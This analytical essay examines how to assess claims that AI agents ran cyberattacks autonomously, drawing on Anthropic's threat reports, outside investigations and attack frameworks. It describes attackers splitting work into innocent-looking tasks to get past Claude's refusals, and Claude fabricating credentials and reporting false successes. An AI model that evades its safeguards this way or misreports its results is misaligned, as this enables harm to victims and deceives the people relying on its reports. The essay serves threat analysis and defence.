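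An unattended task is evidence of capability only to the extent that the model had to respond to things its operator had not foreseen, since even a nightly laptop backup runs without a human. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, ran thirteen agents on a timetable, with no human in the loop, to collect public documents including US military doctrine and contract notices. But the group's operators took a direct part in its intrusions, where presumably more could go wrong.

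Anthropic also warned that autonomy and harm are separate. A human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in the September report. The amount of damage an attack does is therefore not evidence of how much the model did on its own.

### Fabricated results

Anthropic reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the GTG-1002 campaign. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Graham added in his written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security that Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed. Neither he nor Anthropic's report gives a rate for these false results.

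This doesn't refute the claim of autonomy. A model that invents a password, records it as genuine and moves on to the next task has acted badly, but it has still acted without a human decision. Even a high error rate would have little effect on the model's share of the work. If a model does 90 of a campaign's 100 equal tasks and a third of its results are worthless, it has still done 60 of the 70 useful tasks, or 86 percent. A figure of 80 to 90 percent is therefore compatible with a model that is nearly always right and with one that is wrong a third of the time.

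The fabrications cast doubt on estimates of how much work the humans did. Anthropic says that the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully. Yet in its examples, they spend two to ten minutes reviewing hours of work on a break-in, and five to 20 minutes on a database. Some checks are quick, since a false password fails the first time someone tries it. Finding out whether a supposedly secret document is already on the company's website takes longer. So the operators either let errors through or did some of their checking where Anthropic couldn't see it, in which case the human share of the work was larger than it appears from the logs.

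Judging reliability requires a success rate, and the closest available figure is "a handful" of intrusions among roughly 30 targets. If a handful means three to five, the rate is about 10 to 17 percent. A rate this low is possible even when each step usually works. A model with an independent 70 percent chance of completing each of five phases would complete all five in only 17 percent of attempts.

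But even a precise count would not measure Claude's reliability. Anthropic began investigating within two weeks of the first confirmed attacks and banned accounts over the next ten days, so it probably cut some attempts short. Other attempts may have failed because the targets had good defences. Investigators may also have missed intrusions that they could not validate. The successes reflect the operators' work as well as Claude's, because a person reviewed the findings before the decisive steps and could stop an error from spreading to the next phase.

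Anthropic called the fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Since then, attackers have tried to build some of the checking into the scaffold. In Anthropic's September 2026 cases, GTG-50020's workflow retested each finding and added it to the report only if the access worked. GTG-10007 instructed its agents to provide evidence for the vulnerabilities they claimed, and GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, used sub-agents to vet findings from different AI models. Testing a result against the real system is probably the most useful of these checks, because another model may accept the same plausible mistake. Anthropic gives no error rates for the checks, so they could have removed most of the false results or only those that were easy to catch.

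### Questions for any claim of autonomy

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an attack by a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, who broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, from over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Anthropic comments that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work", a claim that readers can practise assessing.

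"Nearly all" of the work could mean nearly all of the token copying, or nearly all of the whole operation, including the original break-in. Copying tokens from a database that is already open is repetitive, and a conventional program might have done most of it. Breaking into the provider would have required more judgement, so the claim would be much stronger if it covered the break-in.

Readers also need to know how long the agents ran without a human decision, which the job's total length of thirty-four hours does not show. An operator could have approved each organisation in turn during that time, or slept while the agents worked. The log would show the longest gap between two human instructions, which would be better evidence of autonomy than the percentage.

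The agents copied more than 2,100 sets of tokens, which is a large number, but readers can't judge how reliable the agents were without knowing how many sets they tried to copy or how many of the tokens still worked.

Finally, choosing the target is part of the work. In this case the operators had access to the provider's systems before the copying began, and the organisations whose tokens they took could be found in those systems, so the agents may not have had to judge whom to attack. If the agents had chosen the provider themselves because they had worked out that breaking into it would expose 200 other organisations, the case would be evidence of a planning ability that copying tokens cannot demonstrate, however long it goes on.

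## Checking a report against outside evidence

In November 2025, the public's only source on the GTG-1002 campaign was Anthropic, which makes the model the spies used. Within days, security researchers complained that nobody else could check its account.

### The objections and the replies

Kevin Beaumont, a researcher based in Britain, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. CyberScoop reports that he saw nothing in the account that defenders could act on. djnn, a pseudonymous specialist in offensive security quoted in The Stack, listed what such reports normally contain, including the attackers' internet addresses, digital fingerprints of their files and the names of their tools. Anthropic gave none of these and named no victims, so an outsider who suspected a mistake had no address to search for in network records and nobody to ask. Martin Zugec of the security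 firm Bitdefender also complained, in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence.

Jacob Klein of Anthropic replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to release them publicly. He didn't explain why in the remarks CyberScoop printed. Some outsiders could therefore check the report, but readers learn nothing from that until a recipient publishes a result. File fingerprints might not have helped much, because the group mostly used free tools that legitimate testers also run. The group's server addresses would have been more useful. Leaving out the victims' names is easier to defend, since a company that has just lost its data may not want publicity.

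Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted the degree of autonomy. He asked why models give attackers what they want "90% of the time" when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and "acid trips". Security testers and programmers use the same models and have every reason to get the most out of them, but they report only modest gains. Attackers also have to get around the models' refusals, so it would be strange if they did much better.

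Tentler's argument has two weaknesses. First, other people had got models to do similar things. CyberScoop mentions the start-up XBOW, whose AI tool topped leaderboards for finding software flaws, and researchers at New York University who automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT. Second, Tentler treated Anthropic's figure as a success rate, when it was an estimate of Claude's share of the work. Anthropic reported that Claude made things up for the spies too, including invented passwords and worthless discoveries. But we can't dismiss his doubt entirely, because Anthropic published nothing that would let an outsider measure Claude's autonomy. Easterly, the former CISA director, asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failure, and for details of which tasks AI had really sped up and which ones standard tools could have handled.

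Beaumont also objected that the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jonathan Allon of Palo Alto Networks told Information Age that the incident looked like a "bog standard attack" of a kind his colleagues see every day. Ars Technica compared AI with Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that has helped attackers without making their attacks much more severe. It also asked whether the group might have broken into more organisations if people had done more of the work.

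Anthropic concedes the facts here. In its report, it describes the tools as overwhelmingly open source and argues that attackers now gain capability by coordinating ordinary tools. The critics and the company therefore disagree about whether that coordination matters. Allon's remark is less damaging to a judgement of what the model can do than it sounds, because a model that can carry out most of an attack that professionals see every day can do a good part of those attackers' daily work.

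Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected Chinese spies to build their own tool rather than use Claude, where an American company could investigate them. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Klein replied that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups and that its targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Its operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. He also had evidence that he would not disclose. Office hours are easy to fake, and readers can't examine the overlaps. If Saade is right about the motive, the case is a poor guide to how spies normally work, but it still shows what the model could do.

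Another objection is that developers have a commercial interest in what they report. Yann LeCun, at the time Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The Stack supports this suspicion with an episode from 2024, when Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with trivial prompting. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix. Clinton answered that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience. This episode is the best argument for the objection because it involves a specific capability claim that seems to have been wrong. Heelan could check the claim because Clinton had given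 an example.

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 includes the embarrassing details that a simple cover story fooled Claude and that the spies reached government agencies with its help. But such a case also advertises the model, and Anthropic ended its report by advising security teams to try AI for defence. The critics have interests too. Meta competes with Anthropic, and Bitdefender and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against attacks. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that any particular statement is false.

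The missing indicators, the unnamed victims and the doubts about China all concern whether the events happened as Anthropic described them. Critics who point to common tools and few successes mostly accept the events but dispute their importance. Claude's independence is disputed on both grounds, since Tentler doubted that Claude had worked so independently and Ars Technica doubted that it would matter much if it had. A full list of indicators would have helped to settle whether the attacks took place, but it would have done little to settle how much Claude did, because an attacker's address in a victim's records doesn't show who or what chose the next command.

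### Who could confirm what

Victims are best placed to confirm the damage. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude created a hidden account on the victim's system, and the victim could look for that account and check when it was created. The victim's records might also show commands arriving faster than anyone could type, but the victim will seldom be able to tell whether a model or an ordinary script sent them, let alone which model.

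Security firms see many customers' networks and collect malware samples, so they can show that scattered incidents belong to one campaign. Other AI developers can look for the same actor in their own logs. Anthropic wrote that the GTG-1002 case probably reflects patterns across all leading models, but acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, so confirming the claim would require evidence from other models.

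Governments can seize servers and question suspects, though they often publish their conclusions without the evidence. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that, in the week of Anthropic's September 2026 report, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of a systematic effort to distil American models. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to the practice since early 2025 and that Google published a threat tracker on it in 2026. Together these accounts make it much more credible that the practice exists, but they don't confirm Anthropic's count of over 151 million exchanges by operators affiliated with Alibaba. That count depends on Anthropic's own logs and its decision about which accounts belonged to whom.

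The most valuable outside evidence about autonomy is a server that the attackers used. It may hold the scaffold, the standing instructions and a record of each session. If investigators seize the server, or the attackers leave it publicly accessible, an outsider could use those records to count how often a person stepped in, without relying on the developer.

A second source can confirm a developer's report only if it had some chance of contradicting it, for example because it draws on an examination of a victim's network. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that keeps a public database of attack techniques and the campaigns that used them, has an entry on GTG-1002 under the name "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign". The entry lists 26 techniques, all citing the same single reference, and its details match those in Anthropic's report, down to the type of flaw that Claude exploited.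 If Anthropic had misread its logs, the entry would contain the same mistake. The entry is still useful to defenders because it sorts the campaign into standard categories, which djnn had complained were missing. News stories that summarise a developer's report don't independently confirm it either, however many appear.

### GTG-20006 and the hotel Wi-Fi campaign

By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing indicators of compromise for several of its cases, including GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor. It also pointed readers to an investigation that Microsoft (2026) had published on 31 July. The investigation covers a campaign Microsoft calls CaptiveCrunch, in which attackers tampered with hotel Wi-Fi so that guests' traffic went to the attackers' servers. Microsoft attributes the campaign to a group it labels Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. The American and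 British governments link Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic says that Microsoft described the method of theft and malware delivery "used here", but doesn't state that GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 are the same people. The two accounts still have a lot in common.

| Anthropic on GTG-20006, September 2026 | Microsoft on Storm-2945, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Redirected hotel guests' traffic and offered them malware | The same method since early May 2026, with affected networks in several countries |
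| Got in through at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, using stolen administrator credentials | Route of entry still under investigation; similar equipment and management systems suggest access to a shared service |
| Tricked people into approving sign-ins to their Microsoft accounts, registered its own devices there and took mail from at least eight organisations | The same trick, device registration and data collection since February 2026; no number of organisations |
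| Disguised a password stealer as an update, delivered a remote-control program with it and froze victims' security updates | A password stealer that blocks updates to Microsoft's antivirus, and a remote-control program disguised as an update |
| Had malware for Windows, Android and iPhones | Windows samples and signs of an Android version; no mention of iPhones |
| Had AI agents rebuild any malware that a security product detected | Rapid changes to the malware; no account of how the group made them |
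| Used AI at every point in its operations | AI supported "a significant portion of these operations"; no model named |
| Stole drone technology, took over WhatsApp accounts and copied more than 300,000 identity records in North Africa | No mention of these thefts |

Microsoft has good evidence for the campaign. It runs the sign-in system that the attackers abused and sells the antivirus program they tried to disable, so it could see both kinds of attack without Anthropic's logs. It also published four domains, six internet addresses and the fingerprints of two malicious files, most with the date it first saw them. Any network owner can search for these. The security firm ReliaQuest had reported part of the activity a week earlier, on 23 July, and Microsoft says ReliaQuest found the same attacks at conference centres and other shared venues.

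The row on how the attackers got in is particularly helpful because Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts fit together without repeating each other, which is better evidence than two identical accounts would be. Microsoft did not know how the attackers had reached so many hotels, but suspected a shared service. Anthropic later described break-ins at companies that operate such services.

AI's involvement is less certain. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, so its statement that AI supported much of the campaign may come partly from the developers. The one piece of evidence Microsoft gives of its own is that the password stealer's code has a consistent style and full comments explaining the purpose of each choice, including how to avoid particular Microsoft detections. Microsoft concludes that the malware's author "might have leveraged" AI to write the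 code, but a careful human programmer could also have written such comments. Even if AI did write the program, Microsoft's evidence would not show that the AI was Claude, or that agents rebuilt the malware without being asked.

The attribution to Russia may also depend on fewer sources than it seems to. Anthropic describes its own attribution as "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft's investigation was part of that reporting by September. Anthropic had separate evidence, such as a Russian-speaking operator with the handle "JackPoterz" and a list of targets concentrated in Ukraine, but the two attributions can't be treated as fully independent.

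Names are weak evidence that the two accounts describe the same malware, since each company labels malware in its own way. Anthropic lists a Windows program called CloudSyncSvc, while Microsoft found one that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service" and was controlled from a panel branded "CloudSync Console". The similar names suggest a connection, but any attacker might choose such an ordinary name as a disguise. A file fingerprint that appeared in both companies' indicators would be much stronger evidence.

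That control panel also shows the limits of an exposed server as evidence. According to Microsoft, anyone who reached the panel could use all its functions without logging in, so Microsoft could describe in detail how the operators managed infected computers and assembled new malware. But the panel was their tool for running the campaign, and nothing Microsoft describes in it records what a model was told to do or how it responded.

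Microsoft therefore confirms the hotel campaign, the sign-in trick and the general design of the malware, and gives some support to the claim that AI was involved. Readers have only Anthropic's word for the thefts from drone makers and the North African agency, and for everything specific to Claude, including how little the operator intervened.

### Cases that outsiders found

When an outsider tips off a developer, as INPACT did about the pro-Russian radio material, the developer can examine its own logs. A security firm that finds an attack in a victim's network usually doesn't have the developer's logs and must infer from the attack that the attackers used AI.

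In a report of 8 October 2025, the security firm Volexity stated with high confidence that a group it calls UTA0388, which it believes is linked to China, had used language models. The Stack quotes the report approvingly because it included indicators. Volexity cautioned that no single piece of evidence could be conclusive. It relied on several together: the pace of the campaigns, their variety and the attackers' "nonsensical decisions".

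This method is most likely to detect AI when the AI works badly. An absurd email is a sign that a machine wrote it, because a person who speaks the victim's language would probably not send one. If a model writes a sensible email and chooses a sensible target, the investigator sees only a competent attacker. Outside investigators will therefore tend to miss the operations that would reveal most about a model's ability. Developers tend to miss actors who hide their purpose well, so an attack that is both competent and well disguised could escape both groups.

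The attack on nine Mexican government agencies shows how much more an outsider can learn with better records. Gambit Security counted both the attacker's prompts and the commands that followed, so it must have had records of the sessions as well as traces on the victims' systems. The attacker relied mainly on Claude, and the attack lasted about seven weeks, so Anthropic's safeguards did not end it quickly, whatever they flagged, though one case can't show how often that happens.

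### A scale of confirmation

Some claims in a case can be much better supported than others, so it helps to grade each one separately. The scale below runs from weakest to strongest confirmation.

1. Only the developer vouches for the claim. GTG-1002 was at this level when Anthropic published it, and MITRE's entry doesn't raise it. Partners who received the private indicators may know more. Anthropic's account of how GTG-20006's agents rebuilt detected malware also belongs here, since the rapid changes that Microsoft saw could have been made by hand.

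2. The developer publishes traces that others can check, even if nobody has yet reported doing so. For the network of scam dating apps, Anthropic listed the names of apps, a web domain and a server address. For the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates it listed internet addresses and Telegram groups. A developer that publishes such details runs a greater risk of being caught in a mistake.

3. Outsiders confirm the operation but not the model's part in it. The hotel campaign is the clearest example. The distillation of American models by Chinese companies is at this level as a general practice, though Anthropic's figures for each company are not.

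4. Outsiders find signs of AI in the attack itself. Volexity's case is here, and so, more tentatively, is the password stealer with the carefully commented code. This evidence doesn't depend on a developer's logs, but it leaves open which model the attackers used and how much of the work it did.

5. Outsiders have a technical record of what the model did. Of the cases discussed here, only the Mexican attack comes close. Gambit's totals for prompts and commands are counts, so anyone with the same records could repeat them. Matching records from the victims and from Anthropic would make them stronger still, because they would show which of the commands had worked and whether any sessions were missing.

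## Separating the model's capability from the operator's skill and software

Even a complete record of a model's commands would not show how much of an attack's success came from the model's capability and how much from the operator's skill. An expert's skill may make a mediocre model look good, while a beginner's mistakes may hide what an excellent model can do. The result also depends on the scaffold, the other tools, the money available and the number of attempts.

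### Why one case cannot divide the credit

Suppose we know how many difficult tax returns each of two people can complete correctly in a week, with and without a model.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0 | 4 |
| Accountant | 6 | 15 |

The model adds four returns to the beginner's total and nine to the accountant's. How many of the accountant's 15 returns we credit to the model depends on whether we add the model or the training first. If the beginner gets the model first and then trains as an accountant, the model accounts for four returns and the training for 11. If the training comes first, the model accounts for nine. The order matters because the model and the training make each other more useful.

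A misuse case usually shows only what one operator achieved with the model. Three comparisons would help to isolate the model's contribution. Watching the same operator attack similar targets without the model would measure uplift directly. Putting a weaker model into the same scaffold would show how much the scaffold and tools can do without a strong model. If a novice achieved the same result with the same model, that would rule out the operator's expertise as the source.

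Misuse cases do include novices, although investigators have to infer how little they know. The cases almost never show the same attack repeated with a different model, because a criminal whose attack works has no reason to try it again with a worse one. They also rarely show one operator working both with and without AI, but a case from July 2026 comes close. Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran the Chinese model DeepSeek in Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, and who also attacked targets by hand. According to UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the hacker sent the agent a single instruction, and the agent then looked for vulnerable systems and attack code without further help. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DeepSeek's attempt to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications,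 failed. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to the manual attacks.

So the agent helped with searching, but the hacker carried out the successful break-ins. This isn't a fair comparison, because the two weren't assigned the same targets, and one failed attempt is little evidence of what DeepSeek could do in a hundred. Still, a model should not be credited with everything that happened in a campaign where it was active.

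### Operators who seemed unable to do the work alone

In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described GTG-5004, a seller in Britain who had been offering ransomware on criminal forums since at least January of that year. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software $1,200. Anthropic analysed the ransomware and judged it capable. It also judged that the seller needed Claude to write the encryption and the code for evading security products, and to fix faults.

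The North Korean remote workers in the same report seemed just as dependent on the model. According to Anthropic, they needed step-by-step guidance to build basic parts of a web page. Yet they passed technical interviews and delivered work that satisfied their employers.

Dependence of this kind is stronger evidence of uplift than a successful attack is, because it indicates what the operator would have achieved without the model. Investigators usually lack that evidence, since a successful attack shows only what the operator achieved with the model. If the ransomware seller could have built nothing alone, everything that works in the product is uplift. Dependence also helps to establish where the skill came from, because someone who can't write encryption code can't have contributed any, except by copying it.

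In a far more successful operation described in the same report, a Chinese actor used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. But Anthropic found that this actor had expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. Someone with those skills might have got into the same systems anyway, so the case is weaker evidence of uplift than a $400 program from a seller who couldn't have written it without Claude.

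A beginner's dependence on a model is useful evidence of what the model can do only if the result works. The remote workers' employers tested the results every working day. Readers don't know of any similar test of the ransomware, because Anthropic names no buyer or victim.

Anthropic inferred dependence mainly from the workers' questions. Its published examples are simulations, not real prompts, but they show how basic the questions were. The workers ask how to check whether a programming language is installed, how to use Outlook, what a database address in a piece of code means, and what a colleague meant by a smiley. The pattern of use also suggests dependence, since about 80 percent of it was consistent with holding a job and only 10 percent was interview preparation. A competent programmer with poor English might want help with an interview, but would hardly need basic components explained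 after starting work.

This method has some weaknesses. Logs record people's questions but not what they already know, so they make people look more ignorant than they are. Anthropic also drew on a large number of accounts, and a few beginners could have asked most of the revealing questions. People who rely heavily on a model may also still be able to work without it. The August 2025 report includes a Russian-speaking malware developer who relied on Claude for much of the coding but knew Windows internals well. Anthropic gave both this case and the ransomware seller's the heading "no-code malware". An investigator who measured only how much of the code Claude had written would probably have found the two cases alike, although the developer understood the code and the seller apparently didn't.

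An operator who needs help doesn't necessarily need Claude. The ransomware seller might have resold another criminal's kit or used another company's model. North Korea used to train its remote workers for years at elite universities, and Anthropic suggests that this training limited how many it could send out. The country could already place skilled people in these jobs, so what it gains from Claude is mostly the ability to place more workers.

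A case published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows how far a weak operator can get. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) draws on files that the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server, rather than on an AI developer's logs. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which guard the entrances to company networks, in over 55 countries. The attacker used at least two commercial language models, which wrote attack plans and so many custom tools that they would normally suggest a well-funded development team.

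AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker got in through weak passwords on publicly accessible login pages, and AWS saw no attacks on flaws in the devices. Inside the networks, the attacker could run standard tools but could not repair a failed attack or improvise when a network differed from the plan. The attacker's notes record repeated failures. The attacker moved on to easier victims when defences were good.

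In this case AI added a great deal of scale and much less depth, but the models may still have been capable of the harder work. AWS describes a person who followed plans that a model had written and got stuck when they went wrong. An agent that could read the error messages itself might have recovered. An expert would also have failed in some of the attempts, because the targets had already fixed the flaws involved. The case sets a lower bound on what the models could do, and this operator's limits may have kept that bound low.

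### Four intrusion cases from September 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop reported this as a finding that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. The report's main hacking cases support Anthropic's claim less well than they might seem to, because Anthropic gives little evidence of what most of the operators could do before they had Claude.

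GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor, was probably skilled already. Spies have long had to rebuild their malware whenever security companies learned to recognise it. This group left the rebuilding to AI agents, while people chose the targets and refined the instructions. The uplift is mainly in speed, since a state service could have paid programmers to do the same work. Anthropic doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how often it succeeded. Although it had observed the group's operations, it concludes only that such actors can now outpace defenders "at least in theory".

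CyberScoop describes GTG-10007 as two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated factory for *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic describes the students as two of several operators. One of them had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking, so the case may not show what novices can do with a powerful model.

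The group had Claude study security products and network equipment around the clock. Claude proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits for them and revised the exploits after testing them on the group's own copies of the products. In one month, a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible *zero-days*, flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about. The operators built the workflows and test systems, and took over when an intrusion looked promising. Anthropic says the operators validated several flaws in one major security product, but doesn't say how many of the possible zero-days were real or whether a manufacturer has confirmed any of them. It also doesn't say how many flaws the same people were finding without Claude, so the report doesn't give enough information to estimate how much Claude helped them.

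The group targeted about fifty organisations around the world, but Anthropic says the group's hands-on work was confined to victims in China. The group also took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If both statements are right, the agents may have taken those records without a person directly operating them. That would be a more important finding about capability than the fact that the operators were students, but Anthropic doesn't spell this out.

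GTG-50014 covers several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, each with its own tools. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an existing program, TruffleHog, to search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Anthropic doesn't say which parts of this system Claude built or ran. Claude seems to have mattered more once the affiliates were inside a network. They set a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and left Claude to make sense of the system, write scripts and run them until the job was done. One intrusion went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

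Anthropic says that these operators often may not have understood the systems they were robbing. If so, Claude supplied the ability to adapt to unfamiliar networks. But ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts, and affiliates with that experience might have managed some of these intrusions without Claude, though more slowly. One attacker claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies the attacker was also extorting. That suggests expertise, unless Claude found those flaws as well.

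GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media, think-tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. The hacktivist got internal access to at least 14 of 42 tracked targets. Claude helped develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist also built a search engine that let anyone look up people connected to a political movement by name. It held tens of millions of records, including national health identifiers. Anthropic stresses that one person created the whole platform.

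The hacktivist supplied the political aim and directed the agents. It isn't clear who first noticed the WordPress flaw, which matters a lot because finding a new flaw usually takes more skill than writing code to exploit it. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced threats, but describes no earlier, cruder work by this person. The evidence fits an experienced programmer with a grievance as well as it fits a beginner. The ransomware seller is still the better case for judging unskilled operators, even though the seller achieved much less.

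### How a scaffold makes operations longer

These operators didn't need a model that could plan and finish a month-long campaign in a single run. A scaffold can make an operation last longer or reach more targets without making the model better at any single task.

An operator can help a model by dividing the work into small tasks. In GTG-1002's operation, small, innocent-looking tasks helped get the attacks past Claude's refusals, and they were also easier for Claude because a short, well-defined task leaves fewer chances to go wrong. If a person or a fixed program divides the work, the plan is evidence of human skill. In GTG-10007's operation, a lead agent divided the work and assigned the pieces to other agents, so the planning was at least partly Claude's.

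Short tasks are also easier to check and repeat. Take again the model with a 70 percent chance at each of five phases, and so a 17 percent chance of completing them all, but suppose the scaffold can tell when a phase has failed and allows up to three tries at each. The chance of completing a phase rises to

$$1-(1-0.7)^3 = 0.973$$

and the chance of completing all five becomes $0.973^5$, or about 87 percent. The model is no better than before. In practice the gain would be smaller, since the tries aren't independent and a failed one may alert the victim. It also disappears if the scaffold can't recognise a failure.

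*Persistent memory* lets an operation outlast any one session. A model instance can process only a limited amount of text at a time, and a new one starts with no record of earlier work. GTG-10007 therefore saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions in files that the next session could read. A campaign can run for months this way even if no instance works for more than a few hours, so the length of a campaign doesn't show how long a task the model can handle.

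Running instances in parallel lets an operator attack more targets at once. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who sought a pre-release Claude model, found a method that worked against an AI company. According to Anthropic, this actor then tried it on roughly thirty such companies in about four days, with small adjustments for each. Thirty such attacks need much more computing than one, but little more ability.

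According to Klein, building the scaffold was the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation. Ready-made frameworks have since made this much easier. Anthropic found that several operations in its September 2026 report used public attack frameworks or versions derived from them. It names GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 as users of such frameworks and gives PentAGI as an example.

Other frameworks work with models from several companies. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes HexStrike AI, which connects about 150 security tools to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and others. Its developer, Mohammad Osama, told iTnews he wanted to give defenders and security testers the speed that attackers were starting to gain. The article also quotes an estimate that a task that might take a person days or weeks "can now be initiated in under 10 minutes". This estimate covers only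 the time needed to start a task and doesn't measure how often the framework finishes one.

Attackers can also combine frameworks. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an attack on a Taiwanese government portal, which Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed in August 2026. The operator combined Hermes Agent with OpenClaw, another open-source agent project, and could run up to eight sub-agents at once. The sub-agents identified 21 other systems behind the portal on their own.

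Security Affairs' *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents* warns that such tools are reaching criminals who would otherwise lack the technical ability for sophisticated attacks. That is plausible, but the existence of a free framework doesn't prove it. A user still has to install the software, get access to a good model and tell real results from invented ones. The framework removes the need for one scarce skill, building an agent system, for experts as well as novices.

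### Does the capability belong to the model or the whole system?

When a model completes an attack only inside a scaffold, we can say either that the scaffold brought out a capability the model already had, or that the capability belongs to the model, scaffold, tools and operator together.

The argument for crediting the model is that most scaffolds contain no hacking expertise. They store files, pass messages and run commands, as they would for any other task. Without the model, nothing in GTG-10007's workflow would have proposed flaws or written exploits. On this view, the scaffold is only a form of elicitation, and the attackers discovered what Claude could already do.

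The case for crediting the whole system is that much of the knowledge comes from outside the model. Security tools contain years of work by human experts. An operator's standing instructions may include preferred attack methods, as GTG-2002's did, and test systems show when the model is wrong. With enough help, a weak model can appear much more capable than it is. Similarly, a beginner who completes a tax return by following an accountant's instructions for every line hasn't shown that they could do it without them.

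A study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking seems to support attributing capability to the whole system of model, operator and software. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. The actor's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score ($r = 0.28$), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of attack techniques was no better a guide to risk. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used. Guru and colleagues concluded that GTG-1002's scaffold set it apart. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* reports that the least capable actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most capable about 20.

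But the study can't settle the question, because every account in it used Claude. Access to Claude can't explain why some actors achieved more than others, though it may have helped all of them achieve more.

The weak correlation between skill and the risk score may understate how much skill affects an attack's results. The score combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact, rather than measuring success. An expert who needs little help from Claude might score low on the model's contribution and high on impact, and the two could partly cancel out. The investigators also had to judge skill partly from activity on Claude, where the model's own ability can make a user look more competent.

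The contents of the scaffold are a better guide to who deserves the credit. If the scaffold is general software that would work just as well for another task, the model deserves most of the credit for the difficult steps, but if someone has filled it with methods for one kind of target, that person deserves more of the credit. By this standard, GTG-10007's research is good evidence of Claude's capability. Claude had to work out what might be wrong with the products' code, although it could consult a collection of notes and earlier exploits. The group's tools made the code readable and ran the tests. The search through 1.8 million apps is poor evidence of Claude's capability, because TruffleHog would do the same job without a language model. Controlled experiments that keep the model fixed and change the scaffold can divide the credit more precisely than any misuse case.

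The division between model and scaffold matters less for judging risk once the scaffold is free to download, as PentAGI is. A developer who releases a model should expect people to use it with PentAGI, and would underestimate the danger by counting only what the model can do without it.

### The decisions that humans kept

The first of Anthropic's two caveats about its September 2026 cases is that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them. They were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from what they found and reviewing the results.

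This doesn't show that models can't make such decisions. GTG-2002, for example, let Claude set ransoms. In the DeepSeek case, UT Austin reports that the agent compared possible targets by how serious their flaws were and how widely people used the software, then chose one without being told to. But these decisions weren't necessarily good ones, and the confirmed damage in the DeepSeek case came from the hacker's own attacks. The cases don't show whether criminals make these decisions themselves because models are bad at them or because the criminals want control over their money and risk of arrest.

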